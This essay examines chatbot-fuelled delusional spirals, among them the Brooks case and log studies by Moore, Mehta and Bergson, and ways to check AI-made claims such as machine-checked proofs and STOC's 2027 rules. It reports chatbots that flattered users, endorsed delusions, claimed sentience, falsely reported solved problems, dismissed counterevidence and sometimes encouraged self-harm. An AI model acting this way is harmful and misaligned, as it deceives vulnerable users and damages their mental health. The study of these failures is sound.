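A person can misjudge their own part in a discovery, whether or not the discovery is real. Kim, Yu and Yi (2026), in *The LLM Fallacy*, propose that name for the mistake of treating work produced with a language model as evidence of what one could do alone. For example, a person who uses a model to write fluent Portuguese may overestimate their own command of the language.

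The paper gives three conditions for the fallacy: the model produces something that would normally require expertise, the exchange is smooth enough to blur who contributed what, and the result reads like skilled work. People then judge their own ability by the result because they can't see how it was produced. The fallacy does not depend on hallucination, since it can occur even when the Portuguese is perfect.

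Kim, Yu and Yi's proposal is conceptual. They support it with patterns from programming and hiring, which they say are not controlled validation. A direct test would ask people who had worked with a model to predict how well they would do without it, then test them without it. Rathje and colleagues found a related effect, inflated self-ratings, but their participants' conversations produced no work that the participants could take credit for.

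The proposal fits Brooks only in part. He spoke of developing "our own mathematical framework based on my ideas", and he described himself on LinkedIn as an independent cryptography researcher after the chatbot suggested it. But he doubted his qualifications from the start. He could believe in the theory without considering himself a mathematician because he thought the chatbot was good at mathematics. For him, overestimating the chatbot may have mattered more than overestimating himself.

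### Why "an AI could not have found this" no longer works

Gemini didn't examine Brooks's mathematics either. Its reasons for doubt were that a chatbot may mirror its user's excitement and report results it hasn't obtained, and that ChatGPT could not possibly solve the cryptographic puzzles it claimed to have solved.

The first reason still applies, but the second is now much weaker as a general argument. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A month later, the company released hundreds more results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent.

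These results superficially resemble the one Brooks thought he had, because in both cases someone typed a request and a model returned what it presented as a major advance. Some such claims are now true, so dismissing them all would be a mistake, but accepting them because AI has become good at mathematics would mean accepting a great many false ones. The news can also contribute to a spiral, since a chatbot can truthfully tell its user that AI has solved famous problems. It is therefore more useful to ask what checks a particular claim has passed.

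### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, so about nine in ten produced nothing for the release. ChatGPT's replies to Brooks, by contrast, described nearly every attempt as a success, from packing problems to alien signals. Users should be suspicious of such a high reported success rate on hard problems.

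According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers came with such code. That is roughly 325 papers, so readers of the other nearly 400 had to rely on other checks.

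The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the release, but this is not an error rate because it counts only errors found within a day.

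The important difference from Brooks's case is that other people could check these manuscripts. Each made a definite claim and gave an argument for it, so a single wrong sign was enough to invalidate it. Chronoarithmics had no settled content that such an error could invalidate. A reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from, even though OpenAI keeps the model closed, which TechSpot reports has drawn objections, and outsiders can't rerun it to see how it reached its results. The evidence that Brooks had broken codes, by contrast, consisted of the chatbot's own reports.

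However, someone still has to read a proof after it is published, and readers are scarce. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called its maths release "the beginning, not the completion", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release*.

### Papers their authors may not understand

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to this problem. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers that solve important open problems, even for authors who don't understand the problem, the field or why it matters. The organisers feared far more submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results.

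The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and the public list has 1,665. That is about double the earlier number, even though new rules limit each author to five submissions.

Authors may use AI but must disclose substantive use. They must also put their names on their submissions and allow the conference to publish them, partly to prevent unfinished submissions. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every author to be human and take full responsibility for the contents, and asks for proofs complete enough for readers to verify the main claims. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences throughout the mathematical sciences to require detailed disclosure. He begins the essay by disclosing that he used a model to find and check facts but wrote all the text himself.

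The most unusual rule is that every paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which a visible author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* forbid using the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, whatever the paper's technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the policy document, which describes the paper as the main thing under review.

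A video tests whether the authors understand their result, not whether the result is true. A mathematician can give a clear talk about a proof with a wrong sign in it. The rule therefore addresses the misplaced credit that Kim, Yu and Yi describe more directly than it addresses false results. It would probably have exposed Brooks, who didn't know what his code did. But it allows AI help with slides and organisation, and viewers can't interrupt a recording with questions, so a well-rehearsed author might pass without understanding much. The organisers call the rules experiments, and authors will not learn which papers STOC has accepted until February 2027.

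### Tests from outside the conversation

A test provides independent evidence if its result depends on whether the claim is true, not just on what the conversation already contains. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the major discoveries people believe they have made with a chatbot are real. If the chatbot endorses all of them, its endorsement leaves the chance that any one is real at 1%, however often the user asks. If a reviewer who accepts 95% of real discoveries and 5% of false ones accepts a discovery, the chance rises to only 16%, because false ones are so much more common. If a second, equally accurate reviewer also accepts it, the chance rises to 78%, provided the two make their mistakes independently.

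#### Machine-checked proofs

For a mathematical claim, a machine-checked proof can be far more reliable than either reviewer. The author writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. Fluent prose and an impressive name don't affect the result. A sign error would normally make the check fail at that step.

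The main weakness of a machine-checked proof is that the formal theorem may not mean what its author thinks. Suppose someone like Brooks asks for a machine-checked proof that every code can be broken, and the formal version defines a code as "broken" if there is a function that turns each coded message back into the original. Lean would accept a proof of this, because the intended recipient of any usable code already uses such a function. The theorem doesn't show that someone without the key could work out that function in a reasonable time, which is what breaking a code means. Someone who knows the subject still has to read the definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

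An author can also add an unproved assumption to the file and derive the theorem from it. Lean can list the assumptions a proof uses, but someone has to check the list.

A correct proof may not be new, either. In 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in published papers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. A website had listed the problems as open because its owner didn't know of any solutions. The literature search was useful, but no proof checker could have shown that the solutions were already published.

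#### Predictions

Brooks had one excellent chance to test his theory when a cryptography expert answered his message and sent him puzzles to crack. Many modern codes use keys of 128 binary digits, and the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 3 × 10^38, so a single correct solution would have been close to conclusive evidence for his theory. It would also have been easy to check, since a decoded message is either right or wrong. The expert later stopped replying.

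Most predictions are much weaker tests. If the teacher predicts that a pupil who moves to a window seat will write a better essay next time, she has roughly an even chance of being right even if daylight has no effect, so a better essay can at most double the odds that her theory is true. Vague predictions are weaker still. ChatGPT warned Brooks that surveillance was "now probable", and he began to peer through his curtains and look for unfamiliar faces at his son's school. He could always find one, and seeing nothing unusual on his street would not have proved the warning wrong.

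People can also make many predictions and remember the successes. If each prediction from a worthless theory has a one in 20 chance of being right, someone who makes 20 predictions has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). Writing down each prediction beforehand, along with what would count as failure, prevents this.

#### Experiments

The teacher could assign seats at random for a term and have a colleague who doesn't know the seating plan mark the essays. Random seating would rule out the main rival explanation, that keener pupils choose window seats. But her class is so small that the experiment could still fail to settle the question. With 15 pupils in each group, the average difference would have to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be distinguishable from chance, and daylight is unlikely to have so large an effect.

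An experiment also fails as an independent check if the chatbot designs it, runs it and interprets the result. Brooks's laptop did run code for hours, but ChatGPT had supplied the code and the interpretation of the results. Simulated data from a chatbot has the same problem, because it will contain whatever effect the model builds into the simulation.

#### Experts who did not join the conversation

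Milton describes another Ontario man, Joe Alary, who believed that he and his chatbot were close to a grand unified theory of physics and had built an AI companion. He spent more than $25,000 on computing equipment over five months, then hired programmers to build an interface and sent them his files. The programmers found meaningless blocks of text made to look like code, each saved over the last. They could see this without reading the conversation, which would probably have made the files harder to judge.

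If researchers ignore 99% of the unsolicited theories they receive, good or bad, then their silence is almost no evidence of any one theory's quality. An expert who does reply may be judging the chatbot's polished summary rather than the work itself, or answering a question as conditional as the one Brooks first asked Gemini.

Reviewers who rely on AI can also lose some of their independence. STOC lets reviewers use language models to support their judgement but not to replace it. If an author's model misses a gap in a proof and the reviewer's model tends to miss the same kind of gap, the second check adds little. In the invented example above, two reviewers who always make the same mistakes would leave the chance that the discovery is real at 16%.

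## Delusional spirals in long conversations

A single transcript, such as Brooks's, can't show which of its features recur in other people's conversations. Moore and colleagues therefore compared the chat logs of 19 users who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was GPT-4o about four-fifths of the time, so the results mostly apply to an older ChatGPT model.

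### What the chatbots wrote

Moore and colleagues read samples of the logs, then drew up 28 codes for things a message might contain, such as praise for the user's ideas. They then used Gemini 3 Flash to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match, and the rest required at least 9.

To check these labels, three of the researchers each rated the same 560 messages without seeing Gemini's answers. Gemini agreed with the majority rating 77.9% of the time. The paper also reports kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority and 0.61 among the human raters, so many messages were evidently hard even for people to classify.

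Gemini seldom missed a match but often saw one that the raters did not. Half of the 560 messages were a random sample, and in that half Gemini found 49 matches where the raters found 25. The study's percentages are therefore probably too high, some by much more than others:

| What the chatbot's message did | Share of chatbot messages, averaged over users | Gemini's matches that raters confirmed |
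|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribed grand significance to the user or the ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that the chatbot was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Dismissed counterevidence | 2.7% | no matches in the test |

The figure for grand significance is the least reliable of the large figures. If raters would confirm only 4 in 13 of all such matches, the true share would be about 12%, although 13 messages are too few for a reliable correction. The three raters also disagreed with one another, and never unanimously found that a message in the test ascribed grand significance. Even at 12%, about one reply in eight would contain such a claim, which seems a lot for a user deciding whether an idea is any good.

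The affirmation figure is more reliable but harder to interpret, because the code includes ordinary encouragement such as "Great idea". Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users, so the study can't show whether 65% is unusual. The figure might be as high for a chatbot that helps someone revise for an exam.

Most messages in these logs probably gave the chatbot no counterevidence to dismiss, so the low figure for dismissing counterevidence doesn't show that chatbots usually took it seriously. The study doesn't report how often they dismissed counterevidence when some came up, which would be more useful. In one example, a test of a user's idea had failed to produce a result, and the chatbot replied that this "does not mean your idea is wrong". Another user brought articles and the opinions of people they knew to a conversation about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed these and persuaded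 the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress.

Nine of the 19 logs contained new pseudoscientific theories. In one, the chatbot gave a mistaken explanation of physics, which led the user to believe they had invented a way to see into the future. The user decided to notify space agencies, and the chatbot responded with flattery. When another user asked for mind-blowing insights about reality, the chatbot produced a framework called "Stillness Wave Theory", which the user helped to develop. These logs most resemble the teacher's daylight framework, because the chatbot supplied much of the content as well as the praise.

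Nine logs, including some of the same ones, involved the belief that the AI was sentient. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. In a few logs, the chatbot encouraged self-harm or violence during a crisis, and one participant died by suicide.

### Which messages came before long conversations

Moore and colleagues also examined how much of a conversation remained after each kind of message. They compared messages of each kind with other messages at the same relative position in a conversation, such as halfway through. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. It was more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, and it also tended to be longer after messages that ascribed grand significance.

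These messages may keep people talking, but the comparison would look the same if they didn't. Suppose a user has a romantic role-play of 1,000 messages and a conversation about a recipe that lasts 20. Halfway through, the role-play has 500 messages left and the recipe conversation has ten. A romantic message at that point is followed by 50 times as many messages, even if the user would have continued just as long without it. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore doesn't correct for conversation length. The analysis shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but not that they make conversations longer.

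Differences between users could produce the same pattern. Among participants with more than one conversation, median conversation length ranged from six messages to 196. If the people who had long conversations were also the ones who became attached to the chatbot, length and attachment would be correlated whatever the chatbot wrote. Long conversations could also be the cause, since many hours of talking may make a user more attached or weaken a model's safeguards. A convincing test would randomly assign some users a chatbot that never claims to have feelings and measure whether they end conversations sooner than other users.

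### How common such cases are

Researchers can't estimate how common delusional spirals are from the 19 logs, because every participant reported harm and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. An estimate would require both the number of cases and the number of people among whom they occurred.

The Human Line Project, a support group through which some participants joined the study, can supply only a count of reported cases. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, told one user that he knew of hundreds of others, according to the Pulitzer Center. Nobody knows how many chatbot users had heard of the group, and those who had been harmed had more reason to contact it. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* reports that Brisson began collecting cases after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, and that he saw evidence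 of harm as the best way to bring about regulation. The cases may all be genuine, but a group with that purpose has no reason to count users who were not harmed.

News coverage has a similar bias. Chung et al. (2026) found that it concentrates on the most severe outcomes. According to Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, their sample was 71 articles about 36 cases, so counting each article as a separate case would have roughly doubled the total.

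Better estimates come from OpenAI, which published its own in October 2025, and from two searches of psychiatric records. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, converts OpenAI's percentage into a number of people. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched records in Denmark for signs that chatbots had harmed patients. Moore and colleagues give the number of cases the Danish search found, and AI CERTS's *Aarhus Study and Psychological AI Impact* gives the number of records. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) did the more detailed search, described in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, using records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

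| Source | Cases | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Line Project | "hundreds" of people | unknown | unknown |
| OpenAI | about 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | about 800 million users in a week | 0.07% |
| Olsen and colleagues | 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed in any way | about 54,000 patient records | 0.07% |
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 patients whose psychosis chatbot use had worsened | 215,712 patients who received mental health care | 0.013% |

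OpenAI's figure covers anyone whose messages suggest psychosis or mania, including people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, so it can't show how many delusions ChatGPT contributed to. It also depends on software that looks for something very rare. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 1,000, it would flag about 0.1% of users even if none were ill, which is more than the 0.07% OpenAI reported. The software could also miss people whose delusions sound like ordinary business plans or physics questions. OpenAI's second figure, 0.01% of messages, has the same limitations.

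Bergson and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, then read those of patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Chatbot use had made the psychosis worse in 28 of the 73 patients they found. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

The 28 cases are surely an undercount, because the search could find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The denominator includes everyone who received mental health care, most of whom presumably never had psychosis. The share among patients with psychosis would be higher and more useful to a psychiatrist, but Bergson and colleagues don't report how many such patients there were.

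They write that their estimate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, but these numbers measure different things, so their similarity is not evidence that either is right. The 0.013% is the share of patients over more than three years whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened. OpenAI's figures are the shares of users and messages in which software detected possible signs of illness from any cause.

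Psychiatrists' impressions also differ. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the Vanderbilt clinicians began their search after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) reports that John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. Both impressions fit a rate of a few cases per 10,000 patients, because a busy clinic might then see several in a year or none.

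### First-episode patients

In the Vanderbilt study, chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients, and 17 of them (61%) were having their first psychotic episode. The share was 8 of 28 (29%) among patients with delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 3 of 17 (18%) among patients who had used a chatbot without harm. The groups are small, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

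Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that people are "hungry for answers" about what they are experiencing. A chatbot will always supply an answer, which could plausibly explain the difference, but the notes may also create part of it. A clinician who meets a patient for the first time usually asks about the preceding weeks, and may record chatbot use that nobody would mention at a tenth admission. Age could contribute too, because the patients whose psychosis had been worsened by chatbots were younger than those with delusions about AI (median 27.5 against 36.5). However, the patients who used chatbots without harm had a median age of 29, so age is unlikely to explain why so few of them were in a first episode.

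People with a first psychotic episode may also have had other mental illnesses before it. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients did. Few of them match the description of a previously healthy person whom a chatbot drove to psychosis.

### Whether a chatbot can create a delusion

Psychiatrists disagree about what chatbots contribute to these cases. A chatbot might cause a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, amplify an existing vulnerability, or supply the theme of an illness that would have developed anyway.

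The best evidence that chatbots can create delusions comes from patients with no history of psychosis. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT heavily while writing his master's thesis and later discussed deeply personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs, and he contacted several politicians about them. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, and doctors found no physical illness or drug use. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time.

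Østergaard, who suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions, thinks the case supports the view that they can lead to severe ones. The case rules out several other explanations, but not all of them. A first manic episode often comes in early adulthood, with or without a family history. Mania also brings energy, racing ideas and little need for sleep, so the man's heavy chatbot use may have been an early symptom as well as a cause. His recovery doesn't show that the chatbot caused the episode either, because manic episodes usually end and long healthy periods can follow them.

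Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues report a similar case in a 26-year-old woman with no earlier psychosis or mania who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother. López González appears to describe the same woman in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. She had been losing sleep, which can itself contribute to psychosis, and the chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." Pierre and colleagues say it is unclear how far such cases are new illnesses rather than existing ones that became worse.

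### Whether a chatbot amplifies a vulnerability

Most of the recent psychiatric proposals take the middle position. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues (2025) borrow the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people. In their account, as Mehta and colleagues summarise it, the user introduces a delusional idea, the chatbot validates it, the user becomes more convinced, and the cycle repeats with a more elaborate idea.

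Other proposals concern what strengthens the loop. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and hallucinations. Augustin and colleagues put more weight on style in their "amplification spiral". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, explains that people build rapport by adopting each other's way of speaking, so a chatbot that mirrors a user's language may gain more trust than its content deserves.

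These proposals describe mechanisms without measuring them. Mehta and colleagues tried to measure one using 19 users' chat logs, which overlap heavily with Moore and colleagues' data. Software labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time.

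| Influence of earlier delusional messages | Turns until half the effect of one message is gone | Average effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
| User on the user's own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the statistical model, it predicted users' messages much less accurately. This is evidence that chatbots do more than echo delusions. The largest effect, though, was the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. That effect is probably causal, since experiments with planted errors also found that language models continue their own mistakes.

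The chatbot's effect on the user is less certain. The method tests whether one thing helps to predict another, not whether it causes it. If a user returns to a favourite theory, for example, the topic may lead both sides to write delusional messages for the next hour. The labelling could also exaggerate the connection. The software read the three preceding messages along with each one, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. The labels also don't measure how firmly people believed what they wrote.

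Bergson and colleagues' ratings also support amplification. They sorted their 28 cases using categories that Torous and two colleagues had proposed. They judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the object of the delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in three. One case fitted no category. At least seven of the first-episode patients must be among the 18, so the raters thought these patients' symptoms had begun before the chatbot made them worse.

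Bergson and colleagues put no patient in the remaining category, "coauthor", for chatbots that develop a harmful story with the user over many exchanges. Yet it fits Stillness Wave Theory well, along with several of the other logs that Moore and colleagues read. Bergson and colleagues probably found no such cases because they worked from clinicians' notes, which seldom record what a chatbot wrote. Such notes also can't reliably show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

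### Whether a chatbot only supplies the theme

People with psychosis have built new technology into their delusions for more than a century. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in some cases through invisible wires. Tong and colleagues mention more recent delusions about websites, satellites and messaging apps. Few psychiatrists would conclude that satellites cause psychosis, and a delusion about ChatGPT may likewise reflect only what was on the patient's mind, without ChatGPT having caused the illness.

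The Vanderbilt records offer some support for this view. Chatbot use had worsened psychosis in some patients, and an equal number had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. In the second group, AI was probably just a theme of the delusions, although some of these patients may have used chatbots without telling anyone. Counting every delusion that mentioned AI as "AI psychosis" would have doubled the number of cases.

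The comparison with older technology, such as satellites, has an obvious weakness because chatbots reply. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist quoted by the Pulitzer Center, says that delusions about machines are old but that people are now having delusions "with the machines". If someone believes the television news contains a private message for them, a chatbot can agree and explain what the message means, which a television can't do. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT it tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to prompts that expressed psychotic beliefs. The test shows that chatbots can fail to challenge a delusion, but it doesn't show how their replies affect the person who has it.

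### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The three accounts can all be true of different patients, and nobody can observe how a given patient would have fared without a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the existing evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. More case reports of the same kind won't change that. Tallies of case reports can also mislead, because *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, another review, counts a commentary and a literature review as "cases".

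Data on whole populations would be more informative. If chatbots only supply themes, the number of people with a first psychotic episode should stay the same as chatbots spread, and only the content of their delusions should change. If chatbots create many delusions, the number should rise, including among people with no earlier psychiatric problems. Amplification might instead make episodes start earlier, or make them longer and more severe. But at the rates in these record studies, a real increase could be too small to notice among psychosis cases with other causes.

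Another possible test is whether cases increased after chatbots changed. Of the 28 Vanderbilt cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But more than half of the study period also came after that date, when the number of chatbot users was growing and clinicians were becoming more aware of the problem. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't separate these causes.

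Mehta and colleagues note that a controlled experiment meant to produce delusions would be unethical. But a developer could randomly give some users a chatbot version designed to challenge delusional claims, keep the others on the current version, and compare what both groups wrote over the following weeks. If the claims faded faster in the first group, the current version's replies must have been helping to sustain them, even if something else had started them.

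## What interrupts a spiral

A hallucination spiral should slow down if the person checks a claim before accepting it, the error is no longer in the context, the AI's replies stop favoring the user's view, or the person gets evidence from outside the conversation. Users can try all four, while developers mostly work on the replies. Researchers have mainly tested these remedies on single answers or simulated users, so their results show whether a remedy weakens one step in a spiral, but not whether it would have stopped a spiral like Brooks's.

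### Warnings, sources and explanations

Many chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin compare 18 studies of how people use AI advice and conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard ChatGPT warning made no detectable difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues made people more skeptical of AI in general, but this didn't significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

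A notice that applies to every answer gives no reason to doubt a particular one. Features that make checking easier have worked better. In a large experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers linked to sources or contained visible inconsistencies. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. An explanation can make an answer feel complete without giving the reader anything to check, as the four stages of the Daylight Fluency Framework did for the teacher.

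A source link helps only if someone opens the page and compares it with the claim. In HalluHard, about half of one model's claims about research lacked support in the sources it cited. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues showed that a chatbot can also mislead by selecting real sources to suit the user.

Blanchard and colleagues find more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail. When Cabrera and colleagues gave people such descriptions for three kinds of task, the participants became better at detecting errors and deciding when to rely on the system. A description such as "this chatbot often invents studies on little-researched subjects" might have helped the teacher by directing her to Orrell and Whitby. The evidence is still thin, and no study in the review tested whether people check risky subjects more than safer ones.

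Nearly all 18 studies measured reliance, but few measured whether people became skeptical or checked anything. This matters because people can rely less on wrong answers simply by relying less on all answers. In a study of 400 participants, Bo and colleagues tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the chatbot when they shouldn't have. In the experiments on wrong advice, feedback did help people tell good advice from bad, but someone in a spiral rarely gets it.

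### Warmth and the habit of checking

Web search is now easy to reach from most chatbots, so checking is easier than it was in many of these experiments. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne studied who checks a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six factual questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was right half the time. Participants could open any website or other AI tool, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

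Checking was mostly a personal habit. For each of the six questions, 82 people opened at least one ordinary web page, while 63 people never opened one for any question. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere and more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions. The people most at risk of a spiral may therefore be the least likely to check outside the conversation.

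The researchers also varied the chatbot's style. A neutral version gave plain answers, and a warm one opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. Warmth had no detectable effect on how often people checked, but it roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer. The researchers think this is a subconscious influence on people who are unsure. However, warmth raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by nearly as much. The effect on wrong answers was barely statistically significant and the effect on right answers narrowly missed significance, so there is little sign that warmth makes people especially likely to accept errors. It may make them slightly more likely to agree in general, but the effect across all answers combined could be chance.

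Opening more ordinary web pages did not make people more accurate either. The researchers chose questions on which online sources conflict, and many participants seem to have stopped at the first page that supported an answer. So a web search is not automatically an independent check, particularly for someone who searches for the chatbot's phrase instead of the underlying question.

### Opening a fresh conversation

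People are often advised to start a new conversation, because an error that is no longer in the context can't influence the next reply. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared this with gentler remedies. In each test conversation, a simulated user pressed a model more and more insistently to accept a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the pressure in one of several ways. Seven small models each answered 500 questions from each of two test sets, giving 14 combinations of model and test set. A combination counted as recovered if the model's answers became nearly the same as without pressure.

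| What happened after the pressure | Combinations that recovered |
|---|---|
| The user asked the model to ignore the earlier messages | 2 of 14 |
| The user admitted to being wrong | 2 of 14 |
| A higher-priority instruction told the model to disregard the pressure | 2 of 14 |
| The model had to check its own answer | 3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaced the conversation | 11 of 14 |
| A factual restatement of the task replaced the conversation | 12 of 14 |
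| The conversation disappeared entirely | 14 of 14 |

The last result was almost guaranteed, because a model that sees only the original question is no longer under pressure. The failure of the first four remedies is more informative. In one test, for instance, Mistral-7B gave the wrong answers an average probability of 9% without pressure, 92% under pressure and 75% after the request to ignore the pressure. Some models recovered much more than the table shows, because the threshold for recovery was strict. On the other test, the same request lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 93% to 11%, close to its 10% without pressure.

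Deleting only the more insistent messages reduced the lasting effect of the pressure but did not eliminate it. In five combinations with a large lasting effect, the wrong answer remained an average of 46 percentage points more likely than normal after a request to ignore the pressure. Deleting the most insistent message reduced this to 41 points, and deleting the moderately insistent ones as well reduced it to 28. It fell to about zero only when all the pressure was deleted. The deleted material included the model's own replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's insistence from that of the model's tendency to stay consistent.

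These models have at most 14 billion parameters and are at least two years old, so current ones may recover more easily. The results still suggest that telling a model to "forget what I said and be honest" is a poor substitute for starting a new conversation. This fits the transcript in which Brooks repeatedly asked for an honest opinion.

A new conversation helps only if the user doesn't bring the claim into it. If the teacher starts a new chat by asking how to extend the Daylight Fluency Framework, her first message puts the invention back into the context. She would do better to ask whether pupils' seats affect their essays. A summary of the old conversation can be a compromise, but only if it leaves out the unsupported claims. In *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026), asking models to summarise a delusional conversation before each reply tended to make them confirm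 the delusion more, perhaps because the summary repeated it. Some chatbots also remember earlier conversations, so the claim may carry over into a new one.

Adding trusted evidence can also interrupt a spiral. When Shnaidman kept the whole conversation but added reference information containing the right answer, average accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. This shows that models will use a good source when they have one. But a person in a spiral would first have to find that source, and once she had, she might not need the model's opinion.

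### Hiding authorship and asking for objections

Another suggestion is to hide from the chatbot that an idea is one's own. *Syco-bench*, a public test of flattery, includes a measure of how much a model favours an idea when the prompt attributes it to the user instead of someone else. It found substantial differences between models, so the trick should matter more with some chatbots than with others. The test examines only the models' replies, so it can't show whether people who hide their authorship end up with more accurate beliefs.

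How the user hides that an idea is theirs probably matters. The same benchmark measures how often models side with the user over a friend in an argument. Someone who writes "my friend has this theory, and I'm not convinced" may get a harsh verdict for the same reason that "I have this theory" gets a kind one. A neutral description, such as "a teacher proposes that daylight improves essays", reveals less of the user's opinion for the model to agree with. Brooks did something like this when he presented his discovery to Gemini as a hypothetical. But he also changed the chatbot, the conversation and the question, so we can't tell from his case which change made the difference.

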